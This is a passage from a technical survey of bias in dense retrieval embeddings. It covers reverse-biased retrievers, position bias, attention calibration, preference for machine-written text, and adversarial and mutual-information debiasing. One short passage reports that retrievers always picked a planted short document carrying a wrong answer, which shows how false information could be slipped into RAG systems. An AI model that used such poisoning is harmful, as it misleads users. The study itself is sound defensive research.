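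The political results varied more. The best score was 0.53 for Mistral 7B and 0.40 for Llama 8B, but 0.04 for Llama 405B and −0.22 for Gemma 27B, which was neutral on its own. Llama 405B does not fit the equation well. It scored −0.81 when it answered alone, yet an almost neutral retriever was enough to balance its answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to high sensitivity, but if $\varepsilon$ were zero, $s$ would have to be about 20, which is impossible on a scale from −1 to 1. So $\varepsilon$ must be nearly as large as $L$. This may be because the prompt instructions were to choose an answer based on the document, which would limit the model's own leaning to a small effect.

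The straight line is therefore a good guide to how answers respond to a retriever, but a developer cannot tell from $L$ alone which retriever will balance them, and has to test retrievers with the language model they will serve. The search can fail, as it did on political questions with Qwen 2 7B, which was too biased and responded too weakly for any of the retrievers to balance it.

### What reverse biasing does to search quality

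The usual score for search quality is NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. If a query has one relevant document, at rank $r$, then

$$\text{NDCG@}k=\begin{cases}1/\log_2(r+1) & \text{if } r\le k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A relevant document in third place earns 0.5 at $k=10$ and nothing at $k=1$. Kim and colleagues averaged NDCG@1 over seven tasks from BEIR, a standard collection of search benchmarks. Each range below covers the best retrievers for the six language models:

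| Method | Gender | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GTE-base | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.519–0.528 | 0.481–0.526 |
| Stretching the query vector | 0.380–0.419 | 0.369–0.506 |

Fine-tuning for gender barely lowered the search score. Fine-tuning for politics lowered it by up to 0.045, about 9% of the original score, with the retriever that suited Llama 8B. The last row shows a method that needs no training and enlarges the part of each query's vector that lies along the embedding of "female" or "republican". It also shifted the answers, but it harmed search much more than fine-tuning did. Choosing at random among the top eight documents made no noticeable difference, because most of them already leaned the same way. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues propose another alternative to fine-tuning, ReFaRAG, which re-ranks the retrieved documents.

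Small changes in the balance of the document collection did not change which retriever was best. But the bias score is an average over questions, so a system that always named women as athletes and men as novelists could score zero. A reverse-biased retriever also suits only the system the developer tuned it for, and people who read its search results directly would see the new skew. Kim and colleagues treated gender and politics separately and did not look for one retriever that balanced both.

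### Training on answers from every part of a document

Correcting position bias instead requires balancing the training pairs by where the answer appears in the document. In MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries with matching passages that many developers use for fine-tuning, answers tend to come early. If every training query concerns the first third of its document, an encoder can lower the loss by representing only that third.

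Yu and colleagues tested this by controlling where in each article the answer appeared. They cut Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one third should answer. Three re-ranking models, which process a query and a passage together, then scored each query against all three thirds. The researchers kept a query only if every re-ranker scored the intended third clearly higher than the other two, which left 481,236 of 2.9 million queries. In a separate check, a language model found the answer only in the intended third for 90% of the remaining queries.

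They drew four training sets from these, each with about 41,000 queries and the same mix of document lengths. One set had all its answers at the beginning of the documents, one in the middle and one at the end, and the fourth had equal numbers of each. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, ranging from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to a version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion). The 32 runs took about 48 GPU-hours, not counting the work of making the data.

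All eight models did best on answers at the position their training data emphasised. SQuAD-PosQ is a benchmark that groups questions by where the answer starts. For answers in its first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B reached an NDCG@10 of 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. For answers beyond character 500, it reached 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends.

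Yu and colleagues summarised the unevenness with the Position Sensitivity Index:

$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\text{lowest score at any position}}{\text{highest score at any position}}$$

A retriever that scores 0.50 at its best position and 0.40 at its worst has a PSI of 0.20. Four of the eight models had these values on SQuAD-PosQ:

| Model | Beginnings | Middles | Ends | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
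| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Across three benchmarks, balanced data cut PSI by 56 to 87% compared with the skewed training set that gave each model its worst result. Ordinary training data leans towards the beginning, so the beginning-skewed set in the first column is a more realistic baseline. Compared with that set, balanced data cut PSI on SQuAD-PosQ by 52 to 86%. Balanced training also maintained average search quality, with the highest mean NDCG@10 for five of the eight models and scores within 0.007 of the highest for the other three.

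Yu and colleagues tested whether the bias came from position itself or from something that varies with it, such as the style of opening paragraphs. They moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document and kept the query the same. With ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings, NDCG@10 changed by up to 37.7 points out of 100, but after balanced training it changed by only 0.7. Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned only on English, showed the same position preferences in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and balanced English data reduced them in all six.

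The pretrained model still has some influence after retraining. Yu and colleagues moved evidence to different positions in documents and measured cosine similarity. For GPT-2-medium, similarity was highest when the evidence came last, whether the model had been trained on beginnings, middles or ends. Its search rankings, however, did follow the training data.

The benefit of balanced training data may not show up in average scores on ordinary benchmarks. On three BEIR datasets, the retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345. Most of that gap came from FEVER and HotpotQA, where the evidence is usually near the start of the document. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced retrievers scored 0.393 and the others 0.351. A developer who chose by the average would pick the more biased retriever, which would be the right choice if real users'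 documents also put their answers near the start.

The unevenness carries over into a RAG system's answers. When Qwen3-8B answered from the top document, the PSI of answer quality was 0.448 with the worst of the skewed retrievers and 0.104 with the balanced one. The training queries were all artificial and based on Wikipedia, though the tests also covered other material, including Korean questions written by people. Yu and colleagues also trained without hard negatives, which are wrong documents that developers often include because they closely resemble right ones.

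### Evening out attention without retraining

A developer can also reduce position bias in an encoder that is already trained. When an encoder uses one token's vector to represent a whole document, attention weights determine how much every other token contributes to that vector. These weights tend to be larger for tokens near the beginning of the document. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2027), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, adjust the weights as the encoder processes each document.

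Their method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives every block the same total attention, keeping the proportions within each block. It leaves alone the share $a_s$ that the pooling token gives to itself. With $n$ blocks, a token of original weight $a_k$ in a block whose weights add up to $A$ gets the new weight

$$\hat a_k=a_k\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\frac{1-a_s}{nA}\right)$$

Suppose the pooling token puts 0.2 of its attention on itself, 0.6 on the first of two blocks and 0.2 on the second. Full calibration ($\lambda=1$) would give each block 0.4. The recommended setting, $\lambda=0.5$, gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Michail and colleagues apply the calibration to the last half of the layers, and only to documents, so searches take no longer.

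On FineWeb-PosQ, a benchmark of longer passages, the three calibrated retrievers showed these changes:

| Retriever | PSI | NDCG@10, answer at beginning | NDCG@10, answer at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.171 → 0.124 | 87.2 → 85.9 | 72.2 → 75.3 |
| bge-m3-dense | 0.190 → 0.129 | 88.8 → 86.6 | 71.9 → 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.259 → 0.096 | 88.5 → 83.1 | 65.6 → 75.1 |

Yu and colleagues' balanced training left a PSI of 0.108 to 0.116 on the same benchmark, so both remedies reach similar PSI levels. However, Michail and colleagues calibrated already trained retrievers, which score much higher on ordinary search, while Yu and colleagues trained theirs on a small dataset made for the experiment.

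The setting also worked on documents in ten languages without further tuning. For the longest documents, PSI fell from 0.62 to 0.50 with gte-multilingual-base and from 0.36 to 0.22 with bge-m3-dense. Overall search scores rose by 2.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. General search quality on a small version of BEIR fell by less than 0.3 points.

At full strength, calibration lowered bge-m3-dense's score for answers at the beginning from 88.8 to 77.3, which outweighed the improvement for answers at the end. The method also needs access to the encoder's internal attention weights, which a company that buys embeddings from a provider does not have. Encoding in a mode that exposes those weights is two to three times slower than usual, and calibration adds another 4 to 10% to that time. Michail and colleagues say that their method does not reduce demographic or linguistic bias.

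### Where the preference for machine-written text comes from

Attention calibration addresses position bias as a fault in how an encoder processes text, but a preference for machine-written text depends more on what the encoder has learned. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tracks this preference through successive stages of training.

They used two datasets, SciFact (scientific claims and abstracts) and NQ320K (questions to Google with Wikipedia passages), each with a parallel version in which Llama 2 had rewritten every passage. They merged the human and machine versions into one collection, searched it, and calculated NDCG separately for each source. Their preference score is the gap as a percentage of the average:

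$$\Delta=100\cdot\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\left(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)}$$

The paper prints the formula without the ½, but its numbers include it. Negative values mean a preference for machine-written text.

Xion and Nejdl started from four unsupervised retrievers, which had learned from text without human relevance labels: Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever. They compared these with versions fine-tuned on MS MARCO, on the human-written SciFact or NQ320K data, or on Llama 2's rewrites of that data. For MS MARCO they used the public release of Contriever and trained the others themselves. These are the NDCG@1 preferences for two of the retrievers:

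| Training | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, NQ320K | E5, SciFact | E5, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | +19.9 | +17.7 | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 | −37.7 | −17.2 |
| Human-written, same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 | −10.0 | +43.7 |
| Llama 2 rewrites, same dataset | −57.1 | −49.7 | −16.7 | −5.7 |

The unsupervised retrievers had no common preference, so the bias is not built into this kind of model. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and dataset favoured machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl call this a consistent shift towards such text, but that overstates their results, because three of the eight combinations, including E5 on SciFact, had favoured it more strongly before fine-tuning.

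Some of the fine-tuned retrievers were also poor at search. One AugTriever version ranked the right human passage first for 3.0% of SciFact queries and the right machine passage first for 6.7%, so its score of −75.9 comes from comparing about 9 queries with about 20. Contriever is stronger evidence because its public MS MARCO version searches well and its preference reversed on both datasets. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* took a similar approach with 13 retrievers and also fine-tuned unsupervised ones on MS MARCO.

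Training on human-written text did not reliably prevent the bias toward machine text. On NQ320K it made all four retrievers favour human text, but on SciFact three of the four still favoured the machine versions at the top rank. Training on Llama 2's rewrites produced a preference for machine text in seven of eight cases, which matters because developers increasingly train retrievers on synthetic text. Xion and Nejdl did not train on an even mixture of human and machine positives, the closest equivalent to Yu and colleagues' balanced set. Instead of retraining, a developer can try to remove the signal of a text's source from finished embeddings.

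An earlier explanation for the preference was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity, and retrievers might score predictable text as more relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested this by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever's encoder and calculating the perplexity of both versions of a passage. If the explanation were right, the version with lower perplexity would usually get the higher relevance score. This happened close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and often less. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

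These results count against perplexity as the main cause. However, the prediction layer came from BERT, and fine-tuning may have changed the encoder so much that the layer no longer gives reliable perplexities. Xion and Nejdl do not establish which features of MS MARCO produce the preference.

### Several biases in one retriever

A retriever can have many such preferences at once. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* describes tests of four of them on 250 factual questions. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the evidence first, repeated the name in the question, or spelled that name exactly as the question did. Each comparison isolated one of these features, and both documents contained the answer.

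A final test paired a document that combined several of these features but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title and mentioned the game's mixed reviews, but did not name the publisher. The second gave the answer in a sentence between passages about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8.0% of cases. Contriever's rate was 0.4% before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 0.8% after.

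This test is extreme because a document mostly about a Nigerian town is a poor match for the question in most respects. But it also shows how someone could plant false information. When the short document included a wrong answer, the retrievers chose it every time, and language models that relied on it did 34% worse than with no document.

Rewriting queries is one way to avoid retraining. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, distinguish biases in how a query and a document interact from biases in how the encoder represents the document. A new query cannot change document vectors already stored. In the paper's tests of five rewriting methods on six retrievers, simple rewriting by a language model reduced the biases by 54% overall but failed when several biases acted together.

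Rebalancing for several biases at once soon runs short of data. Yu and colleagues grouped queries by three answer positions and five ranges of document length, which makes 15 combinations. The rarest combination, answers in the middle of the longest articles, had 8,189 queries, so a set with equal numbers of each could use at most about 123,000 of the 481,236 available. Adding two yes-or-no features, such as whether a document repeats the name in the query and whether it spells the name the same way, would make 60 combinations, and the rarest would have even fewer queries.

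For some features, a simpler solution is to match the negatives to the positive. Yu and colleagues drew each training batch from a single length range, so length could barely help distinguish right documents from wrong ones. This keeps $g^+-g^-$ close to zero in the opening formula. The same solution does not work for answer position, because a negative contains no answer.

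## Fine-tuning against an adversary that predicts the attribute

Balanced data is scarce when a developer needs enough examples of every combination of features. Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't need this data, only an attribute label, such as the writer's gender, for each training text. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the label from the embedding, while the encoder learns to make those predictions less accurate.

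### The two objectives

As before, $z=E_\theta(x)$ is the embedding of a text $x$. A task classifier with weights $\phi$ uses $z$ to predict something useful, such as whether a CV suits a job. The adversary, with weights $\psi$, uses the same $z$ to predict the attribute. Their losses, $L_y$ and $L_a$, are typically the negative logarithm of the probability that each network gives to the right answer. Training pursues two aims at once:

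$$\min_{\psi}\;L_a(\theta,\psi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\theta,\phi}\;L_y(\theta,\phi)-\lambda L_a(\theta,\psi)$$

Training updates the adversary's weights to reduce $L_a$, and the encoder's weights to reduce $L_y$ and increase $L_a$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly $L_a$ influences the encoder's updates. With two equally common groups, an adversary that can only guess has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so ideally no adversary can get a lower loss from the encoder's output. Some other debiasing losses penalise information about the attribute directly, without a second network.

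### One update with gradient reversal

Ordinary training software minimises a single loss, so it cannot directly lower $L_a$ in one part of a network and raise it in another. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. Their models classified images, and the adversary predicted which of two datasets an image came from.

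On the forward pass, when the network computes its predictions, the layer hands on the embedding unchanged. On the backward pass, the software computes gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Here the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder. With a step size $\mu$, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial\theta}\right),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\phi},\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\mu\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial\psi}$$

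Take the CV of a man whom recruiters rated suitable, and suppose that its embedding has only two numbers, one for skill and one for gender, both equal to 1. The task classifier computes the probability of "suitable" as $\sigma(\text{skill}+0.5\times\text{gender})$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. It gives gender some weight because the recruiters favoured men. The adversary computes the probability of "man" as $\sigma(\text{gender})$. These probabilities are 0.818 and 0.731. For simplicity, let training change the two numbers directly, with $\mu=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$:

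| | Skill | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the task loss | −0.182 | −0.091 |
| Gradient of the adversary's loss | 0 | −0.269 |
| The same after reversal | 0 | +0.269 |
| Total that reaches the encoder | −0.182 | +0.178 |
| New value | 1.018 | 0.982 |

Without the adversary, the gender number would have risen to 1.009. Gradient reversal makes it fall, while the skill number rises as before. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.34, the task gradient would outweigh the reversed gradient and the gender number would still rise.

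In the same update, the adversary follows its own gradient unreversed, and its weights for skill and gender go from 0 and 1 to 0.027 and 1.027. The encoder's change alone would have lowered the probability of "man" to 0.728, but with the adversary's new weights it rises to 0.738. The adversary gained slightly more from its own change than it lost from the encoder's, but over thousands of updates either network can come to outperform the other.

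### Why training oscillates or stalls

A simpler game shows why the two networks may never settle. Suppose the gender number is $z$ for every man's text and $-z$ for every woman's, and the adversary has a single weight $u$. Near zero, its loss is about $\ln 2-uz/2$, so one update with $\lambda=1$ gives

$$u\leftarrow u+\tfrac{\mu}{2}z,\qquad z\leftarrow z-\tfrac{\mu}{2}u$$

Each update multiplies $u^2+z^2$ by $1+\mu^2/4$, so the pair slowly drifts away from zero, the point where the embedding contains no gender information, as it circles around it. For half of each turn, $u$ and $z$ have opposite signs, and the adversary misclassifies everyone even though a newly trained classifier could get everyone right.

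Training can also stall. When the adversary gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient it sends back is only 0.01 times its weight, so the encoder gets the weakest signal when the embeddings reveal the attribute most clearly. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes gradient reversal as vulnerable to this vanishing gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a different loss that gives stronger gradients early in training, but saw no significant improvement. An unusual example can cause the opposite problem, a very large gradient. The speech synthesis paper *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes capping the gradient's size as a remedy.

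An adversary that has barely started learning also sends back mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. A large final value carries its own risk. When Elazar and Goldberg set $\lambda$ to 5 in their sentiment experiment, the task classifier never rose above 50%, the level of guessing. *BLIND* (2022), the source of the reweighting method that needs no attribute labels, reports an early attempt at adversarial training that proved "highly unstable and impractical".

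### What the adversary receives as input

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave their adversary the main model's prediction instead of its embedding. If the adversary cannot predict gender from hiring scores, men and women receive the same distribution of scores. In another version they described, the adversary also receives the true label. The scores may then differ between the groups as much as the labels do, but error rates must be equal.

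The choice matters most when the groups differ in the labels. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that every classifier built on embeddings with no trace of the attribute must select the same share of each group. If the labels call 60% of one group and 40% of the other suitable, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In a test on census income data, complete removal lowered a standard ranking score (0.5 is chance) from 0.89 to 0.79, while removal within each income class lowered it only to 0.86. The experiments used tables and chest X-rays rather than text, but the bound applies to any kind of data. Errors here are disagreements with the recorded labels, so where those labels are biased, some of the disagreements may correct the bias.

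Zhang and colleagues also changed the update. Plain gradient reversal lets the main model move in a direction that helps the adversary whenever the task gradient is strong enough. They subtracted the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. With $W$ for the main model's weights and $\alpha$ in the role of $\lambda$, the model follows

$$\nabla_W L_y-\operatorname{proj}_{\nabla_W L_a}\nabla_W L_y-\alpha\nabla_W L_a$$

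In the CV example, the projection removes the task gradient of −0.091 on the gender number, which then falls for any positive $\alpha$.

They tested the method on word analogies. To complete "he is to she as doctor is to …", a program usually computes $v=\text{she}+\text{doctor}-\text{he}$ and looks for the nearest word. Their model learned a direction $w$ and used $v-ww^\top v$ instead. The adversary predicted how far the result lay along a gender direction derived from ten word pairs. "Nurse" remained the top answer, but the next two changed from "nanny" and "fiancée" to "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". This example illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it, and the method left the word vectors unchanged.

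Zhang and colleagues proved that the method reaches the chosen kind of fairness if both networks converge and the adversary is optimal. The proof assumes loss functions with a simpler shape than those of neural networks. They also warned that training diverges quickly with the wrong settings.

Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, used an adversary to change the word vectors themselves. After training word2vec on Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, Kenna measured how accurately clustering separated the words originally most biased towards men from those most biased towards women. Accuracy was 99.4% before debiasing, 88.9% after removing the gender direction, and 66% after adversarial training, where 50% would mean complete mixing. The book yielded only 1,312 distinct words, and Kenna did not test whether the vectors remained useful.

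### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg attached an adversary to a small encoder that they trained on tweets. The task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which looks like complete removal. They then ran their leakage test with a fresh attacker that had the same architecture as the adversary and the same training tweets:

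| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, without → with adversary | Task accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% → 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% → 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% → 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% → 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Fine-tuning against the adversary reduced leakage, but by much less than the adversary's score suggested. In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0%. *TEMPER* (2026) reports the same kind of gap for face embeddings.

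The adversary trains while the embeddings are still changing, so it is always adapting to a slightly outdated version of them. The attacker trains on the finished embeddings and can continue until it stops improving. If the adversary's accuracy is at chance, that shows only that one classifier fails to predict the attribute at one point in training. Some methods that edit finished embeddings can guarantee that a whole class of classifiers will fail to predict it.

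Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting as the cause of the leak because attackers also succeeded on the data that the adversary had trained on. Rare words explained part of the leak. Tweets contained rarer words when at least nine of ten attackers predicted their race label correctly than when the attackers split evenly. The adversary has few chances to correct the vector of a word that appears only a handful of times. Most of the leak came from the layer that combines the words. When Elazar and Goldberg joined this layer from a leaky encoder to word vectors from a well-protected one, the attacker reached 67.8%, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination.

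Strengthening the adversary did not always help. When sentiment and race were independent in the training data, using five adversaries cut the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task. When sentiment and race were correlated, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five, but making a single adversary larger raised it to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

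Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned part of this evidence in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They tested the gender and age attackers on people who had not written any of the training tweets. Accuracy after adversarial training was about 53.5%, and it was close to 50% on most other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews. The attackers had apparently learned quirks of one sample. But attackers on the encoder trained without an adversary also failed on other collections, where accuracy for age dropped from 67.9% to about 50–51%. These results weaken the claim that this encoder held much general information about gender and age in the first place, and they do not show that the adversary removed any.

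The race result is better supported. Barrett and colleagues did not retest it, but Elazar and Goldberg's attacker reached 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. A developer who wants to measure leakage needs both a newly trained attacker and texts by new writers.

### Several adversaries that differ

Five adversaries with different random starting weights may all end up detecting the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushes them apart:

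$$L_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\ne j}\left\|H_i^\top H_j\right\|_F^2$$

Here $H_i$ contains the internal vectors that adversary $i$ computes for a batch of texts, and the double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the product. The penalty is zero when the adversaries' internal vectors are unrelated, so it pushes each adversary to detect the attribute in a different way.

Han and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They used DeepMoji, the emoji-trained encoder, with its weights fixed and two trainable layers on top. In the training data, 80% of the African-American English tweets were happy and 80% of the others sad, while the test data was balanced. The gap columns show how far the two dialects differed in the share of happy or sad tweets that the classifier recognised, in percentage points:

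| Training | Accuracy | Gap, happy | Gap, sad | Leakage from last hidden layer | Leakage from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Accuracy rose because dialect had been a misleading shortcut that no longer worked on the balanced test data. The gap on happy tweets also varied about half as much between runs with diverse adversaries as with ordinary ones. However, most of the improvement came from the first adversary.

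Leakage from the last hidden layer hardly changed. A linear classifier could still predict dialect from it with 84.5% accuracy, even though the sentiment classifier now relied on dialect much less. That may be acceptable if only the sentiment classifier uses these vectors, but a different classifier that another team builds on them would have access to almost all the dialect information.

Han and colleagues blamed this partly on the fixed encoder and concluded that the adversarial loss has to change the pretrained model as well. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes fine-tuning a RoBERTa encoder this way, with gradient reversal at five strengths from 0 to 1. Researchers have also applied adversarial training to search. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) lists it among existing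 remedies for gender bias in retrievers and notes that these remedies can require a lot of computing or reduce performance.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also mattered in Han and colleagues' experiments. As it rose from 0.01 to about 1, both gaps shrank and accuracy improved, but beyond about 16 the model became more biased again.

### An adversary on top of fixed CV embeddings

Developers of hiring software often have to use embeddings they cannot retrain. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), tested adversarial training in this situation on FairCVdb, a collection of 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has structured features, such as education and languages, and a short biography in two versions, the original and a scrubbed one without names, pronouns or titles. Each CV also has three suitability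 scores: one unbiased, one with a built-in gender bias and one with a built-in ethnicity bias. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained on the gender-biased scores, since real employers rarely have unbiased ones, and used the unbiased scores only for evaluation.

They embedded the biographies with nine models, from GloVe and BERT-base to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and stored the vectors. They then trained a small network to process each vector, combine it with the structured features and predict the score. The adversary and its gradient reversal layer changed only this network, so the nine embedding models remained as biased as before.

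A separate classifier predicted gender from the original biographies with 96.9 to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the embedding model. Scrubbing reduced this to between 74.5 and 80.2%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, with text-embedding-3-large revealing the most about gender.

Choosing the settings took far more runs than the final training. For each of several fairness weights between 0 and 5, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys ran 50 trials with different learning rates, layer sizes and other settings, including $\lambda$ when there was an adversary. They kept the weights with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, discarded those that raised the prediction error too much, and picked the fairest that remained. Six fairness weights would mean 300 trials for one embedding model in one condition. Each trial takes little compute because the embeddings are already stored, but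 the same search would take far more if every trial fine-tuned an encoder.

The table shows results averaged over the nine embedding models. KL divergence measures how much the distributions of men's and women's predicted scores differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The last two columns cover the 100 candidates with the highest unbiased scores. They show what share of the men and what share of the women in this group were also in the network's top 100.

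| Biographies | Adversary | KL divergence | Men found | Women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.227 | 93.4% | 39.7% |
| Original | Yes | 0.092 | 91.4% | 60.8% |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.022 | 81.6% | 66.0% |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 0.024 | 87.8% | 69.1% |

On original biographies, the adversary narrowed the gap between men and women for every embedding model, from an average of 54 percentage points to 31. Scrubbing alone reduced the average gap to 16 points. Adding the adversary to scrubbed text helped the models find more good candidates of both genders, but more of the additional candidates were men, so the average gap grew to 19 points. The gap narrowed for five embedding models and widened for four.

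Each percentage comes from one final run, and because the top 100 contains about 50 people of each gender, one candidate changes it by about two points. The three-point difference on scrubbed text is therefore too small to show that the adversary did harm. The improvement on original text is much larger and consistent across models. However, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measured it only in the scores. They did not train a new classifier on the layers that the adversary had changed, and those layers may still reveal gender, as Han and colleagues' layers still revealed dialect.

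## Fine-tuning with losses that separate the attribute from the meaning

Adversarial training removes only the attribute information that one classifier can detect during training. Other losses target the relationship between the embedding and the attribute more directly. Some penalise an estimate of how much information the two share. Others set geometric conditions, such as a right angle between the vectors for "nurse" and "she", or equal distances from a neutral sentence to its male and female versions.

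### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, as *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) explains it. For an embedding $Z$ and an attribute $Y$,

$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the embedding and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common groups, $H(Y)$ is ln 2, about 0.69. If the embedding identifies the group with certainty, the mutual information is also 0.69, and if it reveals nothing, the mutual information is 0. Suppose the only trace of gender is one feature that matches the writer's gender 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.50 and the mutual information 0.19.

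If the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute is zero, no classifier can predict the attribute from the embedding better than by guessing. Calculating mutual information exactly requires the probability distribution of the embeddings, which developers don't know, so they train with estimates. A lower bound, an estimate that never exceeds the true value, is safe to maximise because the true value must be at least as high. But minimising a lower bound can leave the true value far above it, so removing an attribute calls for an upper bound.

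Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, show that adversarial training minimises a lower bound. If $L_a$ is the adversary's loss, then

$$I(Z;Y)\ge H(Y)-L_a$$

If the encoder reduces the adversary to guessing, the right-hand side falls to zero, but the left-hand side can stay above zero. This fits Elazar and Goldberg's finding that newly trained attackers could still predict race after the adversary had failed.

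### InfoNCE for keeping the meaning

InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, doubles as a lower bound on mutual information. *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2020) describes it as a multiple-choice task: given one text, pick its true partner out of $N$ candidates. If that is easy, the two must share a lot of information. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss, derives the bound

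$$I\ge\ln N-\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

With one positive and one negative, $N=2$. If the average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.37, as in the example that introduced InfoNCE, the bound rises from about 0.10 to 0.32. In debiasing, the partners can be an original embedding and its debiased version, or two sentences with related meanings. Minimising the loss then keeps the information they share.

The InfoNCE bound cannot exceed $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates, so with 64 candidates it is at most about 4.2. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the bound is loose whenever the true mutual information is above this limit. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They corrected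 it to give accurate estimates, but the resulting embeddings were no better at other tasks. InfoNCE is therefore useful for preserving meaning, but developers cannot use its value to measure how much meaning has survived.

### CLUB for removing the attribute

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, derived an upper bound that training can minimise. It compares how probable the true attribute is, given an embedding, with how probable a randomly drawn one is:

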